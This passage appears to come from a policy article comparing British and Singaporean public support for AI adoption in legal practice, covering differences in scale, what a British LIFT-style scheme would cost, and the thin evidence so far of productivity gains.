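| Help to compare products | Law Society buying guide | Marketplace and benchmark, both announced |

Britain mainly offers advice and promotion, while Singapore also reduces the cost of adoption. If small British firms hold back because they lack time, money and technical staff, Singapore's approach would help them more than speeches about confidence, but the AI Growth Lab would help more if they fear their regulator. The small firms that told the SRA they needed more information to use AI safely could benefit from both approaches.

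The difference in scale limits what Britain can learn from this. Singapore has between 6,000 and 7,000 practising lawyers, while England and Wales have roughly 170,000 practising solicitors alone. A British version of LIFT would need nearly 600 firms to match Singapore's 23 in proportion to the number of lawyers. If each firm received £20,000 of advice, the scheme would cost about £12m, or eight years of LawtechUK's budget.

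The Singaporean state also has more reason than the British to build a research tool. Most local firms in Singapore are small, and global suppliers give its specialised law little priority. LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and their newer competitors serve the English law market without public help, and the largest City firms can pay for their own AI, so a British LawNet would probably duplicate existing products. A British programme would also have to deal with separate regulators for solicitors, barristers and conveyancers, whereas Singapore has a single legal profession.

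No result so far shows that Singapore's programmes have made its lawyers more productive. Pillai mentioned that the government had raised its 2026 economic growth forecast to between 4.5 and 5.5 per cent, partly because of AI-related investment. Spending on data centres or chip factories would count as such investment whether or not lawyers used AI. The LIFT assessment in 2027 will be a better guide if the ministry publishes what the firms achieved as well as how many took part.
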